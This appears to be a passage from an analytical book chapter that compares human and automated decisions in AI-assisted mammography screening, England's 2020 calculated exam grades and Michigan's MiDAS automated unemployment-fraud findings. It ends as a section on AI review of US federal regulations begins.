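Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to a conference although the AI had tagged them as normal. These led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers, or 94 false alarms for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. Compared with screening without AI, recalls would have been 15 per cent lower instead of 2.5 per cent lower, and detection would have been 16.7 per cent higher instead of 17.6 per cent higher. The programme would have had 56.7 per cent fewer images to read.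 A programme could reasonably keep reading these images to find the 20 cancers, but each one would require a lot of extra reading and many false alarms.

The comparison between the groups is less reliable than MASAI's. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their older software for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original plan and weight the data by which radiologists had read each image and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Several other methods of adjustment supported their result. The number of cancers found after an alert doesn't depend on that adjustment.

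### What follow-up can and cannot establish

A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, but most screened women never have one, so screening data also have the problem of selective labels. Dembrower and colleagues could compare how many cancers each combination of readers found, but they could not determine what share of all cancers each had missed.

Interval cancers provide some of the missing data on women who were not recalled, because a woman with a lump will probably see a doctor whatever her last screening result was. In the MASAI trial, screening found 80.5 per cent of known cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, according to epocrates' *AI assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were not recalled.

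The share of cancers that screening appears to catch depends on how long researchers follow the women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, followed them for 39 months. The first radiologist had found 43.7 per cent of the cancers diagnosed by then, and the AI would have found 54.1 per cent. Both figures are far below MASAI's, probably in part because more cancers have time to appear in 39 months than in MASAI's two years.

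An interval cancer also does not prove that anyone misread the image. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases, they found no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Some of those cancers may have grown after the screening, in which case no rule for settling disagreements about the image could have caught them.

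The opposite problem is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. A pathologist can confirm that it is a cancer but not how it would have developed untreated. Cancer on a biopsy is therefore a proxy target, since screening is meant to prevent serious illness and death.

In the MASAI trial, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, that would have appeared years later, or that would never have appeared.

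The rise in the share of cancers found does not show that women benefited either. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and the AI group had had the same 93 or so interval cancers as the control group, screening would have found 338 of 431 known cancers, or 78.4 per cent. The share would have risen by nearly five points with no benefit to any of the women.

There are good reasons to think MASAI did better than that. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The lowest-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and their number did not increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types.

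The German results are more worrying. In PRAIM, the AI group had one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women. In situ cancers accounted for about 0.6 of that increase, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years. If the AI simply found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round.

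In a smaller German study, the AI and the radiologists also missed different kinds of cancer. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added Transpara to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. Of the 115 cancers, ten were flagged only by the AI. Nine of those were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists flagged, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A programme that only counted cancers would treat the two groups as nearly equal, though missing the second group might do much more harm.

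### Do reviewers discount the AI's findings?

A third review is useful only if the reviewers give each side's evidence its proper weight. A later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, suggests that they may not. When both radiologists had flagged an image and the AI had not, the consensus meeting recalled 57.2 per cent of the women, and 2.5 per cent of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged an image, the meeting recalled 4.6 per cent, and 22 per cent of those had cancer.

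Dembrower and colleagues had already suggested that the people at the meeting may have been swayed towards a negative decision because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious in the image. If so, the trial understates what the AI could contribute. But the later analysis also offers another explanation, which is that the AI's findings are less obvious to a radiologist. The people at the meeting may reasonably have recalled only the few women in whom they could see something.

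The test that Rambachan and Ludwig used on New York judges suggests how to tell these explanations apart. The meeting recalled a group in which only 2.5 per cent had cancer, so its threshold for a recall can be no higher than 2.5 per cent. It dismissed 1,811 women whom only the AI had flagged. If more than about 45 of them (2.5 per cent) had cancers that the meeting could have suspected from the images, it must have applied a stricter standard to the AI's flags.

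There were probably fewer than that. The Stockholm women would have had about 98 interval cancers at the rate seen in MASAI's control group. Google's system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers in the British study, and if the Stockholm AI did the same, it flagged about 24. This is a rough estimate based on different programmes, and it omits cancers found at the next screening. Even a low total would not show that the meeting's decisions were right, because the meeting might have dismissed some women with high scores whose risk was well above 2.5 per cent. The planned follow-up in Stockholm should help, because it will examine interval cancers in women whom the AI flagged and the meeting dismissed.

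The gap is smaller in Lehnen and colleagues' data. Their consensus conferences recalled 149 (17 per cent) of the 861 women whom only the AI had flagged, and ten of those recalled (6.7 per cent) had cancer. They recalled 414 (40 per cent) of the 1,041 women whom only radiologists had flagged, and 13 of those recalled (3.1 per cent) had cancer. The difference in cancer rates is in the same direction as in Stockholm, but with so few cancers it could easily be due to chance.

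A programme could respond by changing who reviews the AI's findings. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) used AI to flag images that both radiologists had passed, and a single radiologist then reviewed these separately. The process found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. The reviewer still knows that two colleagues passed the images. A programme could remove that influence by mixing in images that only a radiologist had flagged and concealing the source of each flag.

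Giving the third review to AI looks less attractive. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) applied AI to 2,257 examinations that had led to recalls after double reading and arbitration. At the reported cut-off, the AI would have prevented 30 per cent of the false alarms but reduced the share of cancers found from 96.7 to 91.1 per cent, missing about 17 more of the 305 cancers. The system is old, and a newer one might do better. But wrongly dismissing a finding does more harm than wrongly sending a woman for another scan, because a recall provides more information.

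### From trials to screening programmes

MASAI's final results have strengthened the case for adopting AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, says they confirm a role for AI-supported reading in future screening. The panel is not a national screening authority, so its paper does not oblige any programme to adopt AI. The paper also interprets the additional cancers detected in MASAI as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is plausible given the types of cancer found, but the fall in interval cancers was too small to prove it.

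A programme that adopts AI must also choose a cut-off score for flagging images and keep checking it. In ScreenTrustCAD, the researchers set the cut-off using older mammograms from two Stockholm hospitals, and the AI then increased detection by more than they had aimed for. When twelve British sites ran Google's system on 9,266 current cases without letting it affect care, its scores were distributed differently from those in the older data, and the cut-off needed resetting. Changing the cut-off changes which images the AI flags, and so how many disagreements the radiologists have to settle.

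## Teachers' grades and calculated grades in England, 2020

No one could check whether the teachers' grades or the calculated grades were more accurate in 2020, because pupils in England never sat the examinations that the grades were meant to predict. By contrast, when a radiologist and an AI system disagree about a mammogram, a biopsy or a later diagnosis often shows which was right.

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's GCSE and A-level examinations in England because of the pandemic. GCSEs are usually taken at 16 and A levels at 18. Universities use A levels to choose students, and the grades run from A* to E, with U for ungraded. A speaker in Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) said the chair of Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, had told MPs that Ofqual first advised holding the examinations with social distancing.

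### Why each pupil had two grades

The technical details come from Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). In each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils within each grade. They could not tell pupils or parents what they had submitted.

Ofqual always planned to adjust the teachers' grades. On 31 March the education secretary had directed it to standardise grades across schools and keep their distribution similar to that of earlier years. Past research also gave it reason to doubt the grades' accuracy. When teachers predict grades, about half of their predictions are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. But their predictions correlate well with the real grades (0.76 to 0.85), which suggests that teachers are better at ranking pupils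 than at judging the standard they will reach. Ofqual therefore kept each school's rank order and used a statistical model to decide how many pupils would get each grade.

The teacher's grade was close to a human-only result, although some schools used their own past results as a guide because they knew the model would use them too. The model produced the calculated grade, but that grade depended on a teacher's ranking of the students.

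### How the model could lower an able pupil's grade

For each grade, the model predicted the share of a school's pupils who would get that grade or better in a subject:

predicted share = c + r × (q − p).

Here c is the share of pupils at that school who did so in recent years (three years, for A levels). The terms p and q adjust for changes in pupils' ability: p is the share expected among the school's past pupils, and q is the share expected among this year's, both based on national data on how GCSE results relate to A-level results. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were on file, using the lower of the proportions for the past and present groups.

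The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades to pupils in rank order. Finally, they shifted the grade boundaries in each subject to bring national results into line with those predicted from pupils' earlier attainment.

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for a subject every year, and nobody in the last three years got better than a B. This year's pupils have the same GCSE results as their predecessors, except that a girl in the top tenth nationally takes the place of a pupil in the fifth tenth. In an illustrative subject in Ofqual's report, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent in the fifth tenth. As one of 20 pupils, she raises the school's predicted share of A*s by a twentieth of the difference, or 1.8 percentage points.

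| Grade or better | Past share | Adjustment | Predicted share | Pupils out of 20 | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0% | +3.6 | 3.6% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 10% | +3.4 | 13.4% | 3 | 5 |

Her teachers gave her an A* and ranked her first. The model predicts about a third of an A* for the class, which rounds to none, so she gets an A. The pupil ranked second drops from an A to a B, and the fourth and fifth drop from a B to a C. The last step could still move a pupil who was close to a grade boundary. She would have received an A* at a school where 10 per cent of pupils usually got one, if she had ranked first or second there.

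Schools that had recently improved also could not get credit for it. Ofqual considered projecting each school's trend forward, but found that only 0.8 per cent of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in two consecutive years, so most apparent trends would have been noise.

The model also based the number of fails at a school partly on the school's past results. In Ofqual's worked example, the pupil ranked last of 35 gets a U, mainly because 4 of the school's 89 earlier pupils did. Nationally, 0.3 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades were Us, compared with 1.8 per cent of the calculated grades, a difference of nearly 11,000 grades.

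### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

A school's past results say little about a class of four. If 10 per cent of earlier pupils got an A, the model predicts 0.4 of an A, and one unusually good or bad pupil can make the prediction badly wrong. Ofqual therefore gave the teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry in the past data:

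H = 2 / (1/n now + 1/n past).

If a class stays the same size for all four years, H is 1.5 times that size. Pupils received their teachers' grades if H was below 5. Between 5 and 15, the model blended the teachers' distribution of grades with its own, and above 15 it used only its own. Pupils in a steady class of three (H = 4.5) therefore received their teachers' grades, while in a steady class of ten (H = 15) the teachers' grades had no weight.

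This was statistically sensible, but it meant that only small classes benefited from teachers' optimistic grading. In German, where 70 per cent of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades unchanged, the share of pupils with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, where 8 per cent of schools had classes that small, it was 0.5 points above. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points in independent schools and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual attributes such differences to the variation seen in any year, but class size is probably part of the explanation.

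Ofqual could have cancelled out the effect nationally by marking large classes down further. It refused, because pupils in those classes would then have got worse grades than the statistics justified. But they still competed for university places against pupils with unadjusted grades.

### How often the two grades differed

The table gives the cumulative share of A-level grades in England, from Ofqual's figures.

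| Grade or better | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| E | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Of 718,276 A-level grades, 58.7 per cent were the same under both methods. The calculated grade was lower than the teachers' grade in 39.1 per cent, or about 281,000, and higher in 2.2 per cent. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5 per cent of all grades fell by two or more. These figures understate how far the model differed from the teachers, because pupils in the smallest classes kept their teachers' grades by design.

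Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that overall reductions were similar across socio-economic groups. However, richer pupils lost more than poorer ones at A and A*, while the reverse was true at lower grades.

### Testing the model on 2019

Ofqual chose this model after testing how well several models predicted the 2019 results from those of earlier years. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of its predictions were within one grade of the pupil's real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants in the subject. The same was true in 12 of 22 GCSE subjects. In GCSE mathematics, English language and English literature, at least 99 per cent of predictions were within one grade. Ofqual considered the model's rate of exact matches similar to the rate at which examiners award the same grade as a senior examiner.

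The tests had a serious limitation because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and instead ranked the pupils by the marks they had actually achieved. The tests therefore show how well the model could predict a school's spread of grades, and how accurate individual grades would be if every teacher had ranked every pupil correctly. Real rankings contain mistakes, so the calculated grades in 2020 were probably less accurate than those in the tests.

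Accuracy to within one grade is also too loose a standard for comparing the two methods. The teacher's grade and the calculated grade were within one grade of each other in 96.4 per cent of A-level cases, so by that standard they hardly ever disagreed. But a difference of one grade could mean that a pupil missed a university offer of three As. Ofqual also had no equivalent test of the teachers' grades, because teachers had never before submitted grades that would count as results.

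### Publication, protest and withdrawal

MPs had raised concerns before the results came out. The cross-party Education Committee published *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) on 11 July. According to The Sunday Post's *Students risk missing out on deserved exam results this summer, MPs warn* (2020), the committee found that not all pupils could use the process for appealing against discrimination. The committee's chair, Halfon, was worried about the teachers' grades as well as the model. In *The unconscious bias of standardised grades means that not all pupils will* (2020), he reported concerns that teachers underestimate high-attaining pupils from poor backgrounds.

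Ofqual had explained the general approach in a film and a factsheet. But it told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would withhold the precise details until results day, so that schools could not work out their results early. Outside statisticians therefore could not check the final version of the method before it affected anyone.

A-level results came out on 13 August. Appeals offered little to a pupil who simply thought her grade was wrong. There were no scripts for an examiner to re-mark, as there would be in a normal year. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), its guidance for pupils and parents, distinguished challenges to a school's grades or ranking from a school's challenge to how the model had operated.

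Pupils protested in the streets. On 14 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review of the models used across the United Kingdom. AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) reports that the society's vice-president for education, Sharon Witherspoon, blamed a lack of transparency for the distress of thousands of students.

Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August, four days after publishing them. Each pupil then received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

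The calculated grade was higher than the teachers' grade in only about 2.2 per cent of A-level cases, so awarding the higher of the two was close to awarding the teachers' grades. The final share of grades at A or above must have been between 37.7 per cent, the share in the teachers' grades, and about 40 per cent, compared with 25.2 per cent in 2019.

Many more pupils met the conditions of their university offers under the teachers' grades. Under the calculated grades, 19.5 per cent of pupils taking three A levels had AAA or better, not far above the 17.9 per cent in 2019. Ofqual had warned that using the teachers' grades would probably affect admissions. The government lifted its cap on student numbers so that universities could take more of the pupils who had met their offers. This made generous grades less harmful to other applicants, although popular courses still had limited places.

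The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) published the official review of the models in March 2021. It looked for lessons about public confidence and did not try to judge individual results or the best way to award grades without examinations (*Review of approach to developing statistical models designed for awarding 2020 exam*, 2020). OSR worried that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash (*OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models to award*, 2021).

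### Accuracy for the group and for the pupil

The best argument for the calculated grades was fairness between schools. Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard, and it found that some schools had been more optimistic than others. If two schools had equally good pupils and one graded them generously, its pupils would win places at the expense of the other's. Pupils from 2019 and 2021 would also have to compete with 2020 pupils whose grades were inflated. Giving everyone the higher of the two grades protects pupils whose school was too strict, because they can't receive less than the calculated grade. But pupils whose school graded accurately still lose out to those at generous schools.

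A different advantage of the teacher's grade was that it rested on the pupil's own work. The model lowered grades because of earlier pupils' results at the school. A pupil could not have prevented that, and evidence of her own ability could have changed it only by changing her place in the ranking. Gordon Allport's objection to applying group rates to individuals is stronger here than in bail decisions, because in a normal year a pupil's grade depends on what she writes in the examination.

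A set of grades can be right for the group and still be wrong for more of its members than another set, so the calculated grades were not necessarily more accurate, even if the teachers' grades were fairer to individuals. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. They knew that some pupils would have a bad day, but not which ones.

If ten pupils each have a 70 per cent chance of a B and a 30 per cent chance of a C, the most likely grade for each is a B, so a teacher following the instructions submits ten Bs and can expect seven to be right. The examination would produce about seven Bs and three Cs, and a model has to give three pupils a C to match that distribution. If the ranking contains no information about which pupils will get the Cs, the model can expect to be right about 4.9 of its seven Bs and 0.9 of its three Cs. That is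 5.8 correct grades in all, fewer than the teacher's seven, even though the model's distribution is correct.

Lowering a pupil's grade improves accuracy only if she was more likely to get the lower grade than the higher one. A good ranking helps to find such pupils, and a school that had been far too optimistic would have had many of them. Ofqual's first aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, but the education secretary also wanted the usual distribution of grades. These two goals conflict whenever results depend partly on luck.

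Ofqual accepted that under-grading a significant proportion of pupils would do much more harm than over-grading them, because the grades were meant to let pupils move on to the next stage of their lives. This is a good reason to give a pupil the higher of two uncertain grades, but it weakens as places become scarcer, because each over-graded applicant may then displace someone else.

### Why later results cannot settle it

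In the bail studies, outcomes were missing for the defendants whom judges had detained, a problem known as selective labels. Here the relevant outcome is a grade in the summer 2020 exams, which is missing for every pupil because the exams were cancelled. Ofqual wrote "We will never know" about pupils who believed they would have done better.

Pupils who were unhappy with their grades could sit an exam that autumn. Their results are a poor substitute for those of the cancelled summer exams, because these pupils chose to sit the exam and had extra months to prepare, after their schools had been closed for a long time.

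A researcher could also compare the university results of students on the same course who all entered with an A in a particular subject, some with a calculated grade of A and others with a calculated grade of B. If the second group did worse, the calculated grades contained information that the teachers' grades lacked. If the two groups did equally well, the reduction would look unjustified, at least for students on that course. A similar comparison could test whether the model was too harsh on strong pupils from schools with weak past results.

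Such a study would still measure how well each grade predicts success at university, which is a proxy for the examination result. A student might do badly in her degree because she was ill or chose the wrong subject, and still have deserved her A. The grade may also have affected how well she did, by getting her into a more demanding course or one with better teaching. Because every pupil received the higher grade, there is no group with the lower one to compare them with.

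## Automated fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment insurance

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software issue findings of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015, then took two years to finish reviewing them. England's exam regulator, by contrast, withdrew its calculated grades four days after publishing them. The fraud findings were also more serious than a low grade or a high risk score, because each accused a person of deliberate wrongdoing.

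The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), a lawsuit by five people who had received unemployment benefits. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed chains of if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees. The agency wrote the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code.

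### From a wage record to a penalty

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and flagged a claim if the two were inconsistent. A former employer could also prompt an investigation by protesting that the claimant had quit.

People claim benefits by the week, but employers reported some wages only by the quarter. If neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable weekly figures, the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. After averaging, he appears to have earned about $460 every week, so his truthful claims look false. The agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the five, listed earnings of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

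After flagging a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply if she had chosen electronic messages and 14 if she used the post. The form referred to "a question of eligibility" without explaining what the agency suspected. It warned that the agency would decide on the information it had if she did not reply, but not that the rules would then produce a finding of fraud, meaning that she had knowingly misled the agency. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent, and some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

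The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500, and four times if it was $500 or more. For those 13 weeks, the agency demanded that Cole repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for payment with interest, then intercepted her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

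Many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire reached her online account in May 2014, and the finding followed a year later.

### Where the agency removed people

Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire. When the software moved a case forward by itself, it recorded the word "batch" in the file. An employee had opened the three cases against Kristen Mendyk, another of the five. The software then moved each one from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and recorded "batch" for those steps. Nobody had to read the file, speak to the claimant or consider whether she had meant to deceive anyone.

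A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended a different design, in which MiDAS would propose a decision and an examiner would review it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, so the design would have created a presumption in favour of the tool. But the request for bids, which CSG helped to write, called for software that could decide every type of issue without staff. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too punitive. Given what the agency later found, that reluctance may have been good judgement.

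Staff who did decide cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they too had to find fraud when a claimant did not reply. Their findings were at most aided decisions, and some were the tool's result issued under an employee's name.

### The agency's review of its own findings

In December 2016 the agency announced the results of a first review of 22,427 cases. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that the agency had overturned 93 per cent of them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) adds that Congressman Sander Levin then called for a review of every automated finding.

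*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's interim figures for fraud findings made with staff involvement. The final figures, which cover people who had not appealed, are in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Findings re-examined | Announced | Number | Share reversed |
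|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff involved, interim | May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final | August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 70 per cent of the 62,784 findings in the final review and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The 85 per cent figure is better to use than the 93 per cent figure because it covers nearly twice as many cases. If the 40,195 cases include all those in the first review, the agency reversed about 75 per cent of the rest. People often quote the 93 per cent figure and credit it to the state's Auditor General, as the federal appeals court did in 2019. But according to the District Court's second *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* opinion (March 2021), the state never produced the audit, and the claimants had taken the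 figure from news articles.

### What the two reversal rates can show

The computer and the staff handled different cases, and no case had both a human-only result and a tool's result. The difference between the error rates, 85 per cent without a person and 44 per cent with one, therefore does not show that adding a person reduced errors.

Differences between the cases handled by the computer and by staff could account for the whole gap in reversal rates. Suppose both processes were wrong in 90 per cent of cases where the claimant had not replied and 30 per cent of cases where she had. If 90 per cent of the computer's cases had no reply but only 20 per cent of the staff's did, the agency would reverse 84 per cent of the computer's findings and 42 per cent of the staff's. The agency did not publish the figures needed to rule this out.

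The reviewers' standard also affected the results. In the interim figures, 72 per cent of the reversals were cases in which the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of these claimants may have lied about their earnings, but the agency could no longer prove it. The other reversals amounted to only 13 per cent of the cases reviewed. Staff made other mistakes in at least that share of cases, and possibly more, since some of the averaging cases may have had further faults.

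Most of the reversals in the final review involved claimants who had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Averaging explained most reversals of findings that involved staff, at least in the interim figures, so lack of intent was probably the main reason for reversing the computer's findings. The software often correctly identified an overpayment but was wrong about the intent that justified the penalty. Staff may have caught more of these mistakes, or they may have received cases where intent was easier to judge.

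The agency reviewed only findings of fraud, so no one knows how many real frauds the computer or the staff missed. The figures therefore can't show which process was better for a given weighting of false accusations against missed frauds. They do show that most of the automated findings were overturned on review, and that staff involvement was a poor safeguard. Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency, changed its decision in 41 per cent of all their cases in the year to September 2016. That figure isn't directly comparable, because people choose whether to appeal, but it is another reason to doubt that putting staff in charge was enough.

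### Notice, hearings and responsibility

The U.S. and Michigan constitutions forbid the state from taking a person's property without due process of law. This generally means the state must tell the person what it accuses them of and give them a chance to answer before taking anything.

The agency's director switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, including in cases about late filing. The following month, a Labor Department official told her that every finding of fraud needed a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make one. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The Labor Department formally ruled against the agency that November. The state settled a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings.

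In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), agency officials argued that MiDAS, not they, had made the findings. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself". According to Justia's summary, the court held that the claimants had adequately alleged a violation of their right to a hearing before the agency took their property, and that this right was already clearly established.

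The District Court then held that the questionnaire was inadequate because it did not say what the claimant had supposedly done. A later notice explained why the agency believed it had overpaid her, but only after the agency had made its finding. The court applied a test that weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the cost to the government. An unemployed person had a great deal at stake, and adding a reason to a form letter would have cost little.

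FAST argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. The court rejected that defence and left a jury to decide whether FAST and CSG had caused the claimants' injuries.

The same opinion shows that a fair process and a correct result are different things. One of the five, Hyon Pak, had received an older questionnaire that explained the evidence against him, and had answered it in writing. An employee swore that she had then decided his case. The court found no violation, yet the agency later reversed its findings against him. Mendyk and Cole had admitted fraud in bankruptcy settlements, but the court let their claims continue, because even someone who did commit fraud is entitled to due process. (The admissions are weak evidence of guilt, since the state accepted about a third of the money that each woman agreed she owed.)

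In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ended the case against the two remaining officials in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw). It relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had made it clear that their conduct was illegal. By then the evidence showed that the agency had not cut off benefits that any of the four remaining claimants were still receiving. It had taken money or refused new benefits only months or years after sending notices that explained how to appeal. The judges found no earlier case that clearly made this illegal, and did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

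Grant Bauserman sued the agency itself. He had received notices in December 2014 saying that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time. The agency took his tax refund the following June anyway. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature may create such a right to damages.

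The state settled the case in October 2022. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). People who had lost money earlier could not take part, although MiDAS had been running since October 2013.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The law also cut the time the agency has to issue a finding from six years to three. It is narrower than European rules on automated decisions.

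### Why an accusation needs more than a prediction

A judge setting bail has to act on a prediction about what the defendant will do, but a fraud finding is about whether the claimant has already committed fraud, which depends on what she knew and intended when she filled in a form. Gordon Allport's objection to applying group rates to individuals is therefore strong here too.

In the earlier cases, a judge or call screener might have had information that the tool lacked. In Michigan, the person most likely to have it was the accused, who knew which weeks she had worked and why she had ticked a particular box. A hearing can make decisions more accurate as well as fairer because it lets the agency learn these facts. In 15 per cent of the reversals in the interim figures, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5 per cent it considered information that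 had arrived after the original decision.

The burden of proof determines who loses when information is missing. An agency that accuses someone of fraud should have to prove it, but under MiDAS, missing wage figures and unanswered questionnaires counted against the claimant. When reviewers later required weekly figures from the employer, thousands of fraud findings failed review, many without any new evidence about what the claimant had done.

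The burden of proof also limits how heavily an agency can reasonably weigh missed fraud against false accusations. If the 15 per cent of automated findings that survived review were the only correct ones, issuing all of them made sense only if the agency considered one missed fraud as bad as nearly six false accusations. That would be hard to defend when the penalty was up to four times the debt. But a 15 per cent chance of fraud could easily justify starting an inquiry with a polite letter asking about someone's wages.

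Mistakes of this kind are also hard to reverse. The agency had demanded $7,095 from Cahoo, plus a penalty of $28,380. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, and the agency reconsidered her case around February 2017, a few weeks after the court had discharged her debts. A refund would not have undone the bankruptcy. In the interim figures, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of the reversed cases, often because it had not collected any of the penalty. People in the other cases may have lost no money, but they had still lived with a debt and an accusation of fraud. The agency had far less to lose by waiting, since the law then gave it six years to issue a finding.

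### Would a better tool have avoided this?

MiDAS is weak evidence against algorithmic tools in general. Its worst faults were its use of averaged wages, a vague form and a rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. A person following the same rules would have made the same mistakes. The data may also have been faulty. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem transferring records from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Correct records, weekly wage figures and a plain letter would probably have prevented many false findings without changing who made the decisions.

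This is a good argument for fixing the process but a weaker one for letting a better tool make the findings. Such a tool could help the agency choose more carefully whom to investigate. But a model trained on the agency's past findings would predict whom the agency used to accuse, which is a poor guide to fraud because the agency has reversed most of those findings. A model trained on the reviewed cases would do better, but judging intent would still require the claimant's own account.

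Requiring a person to decide also has drawbacks. Michigan Capitol Confidential, an outlet of the Mackinac Center think tank, reported on a state audit of fraud investigations during and after the pandemic. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. Many of those claims may have been bogus, but honest claimants also go without money while their files sit unread. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency said it would replace its computer system. A new system could shorten the wait by clearing honest claims automatically, since paying a claim accuses no one. That could also give staff more time to hear from the people the system flags.

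## AI review of federal regulations in the United States

Federal agencies in the United States have used AI to judge their own regulations as well as people's cases. In what officials call retrospective review, an agency re-examines existing rules and decides whether to keep, correct, change or repeal them. The wrongful repeal of a regulation can harm everyone it protects, whereas each false fraud finding in Michigan harmed one claimant. A false alarm here means flagging a rule that should stay as it is, and a miss means passing over one that needed attention.

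### Four pilots before 2025

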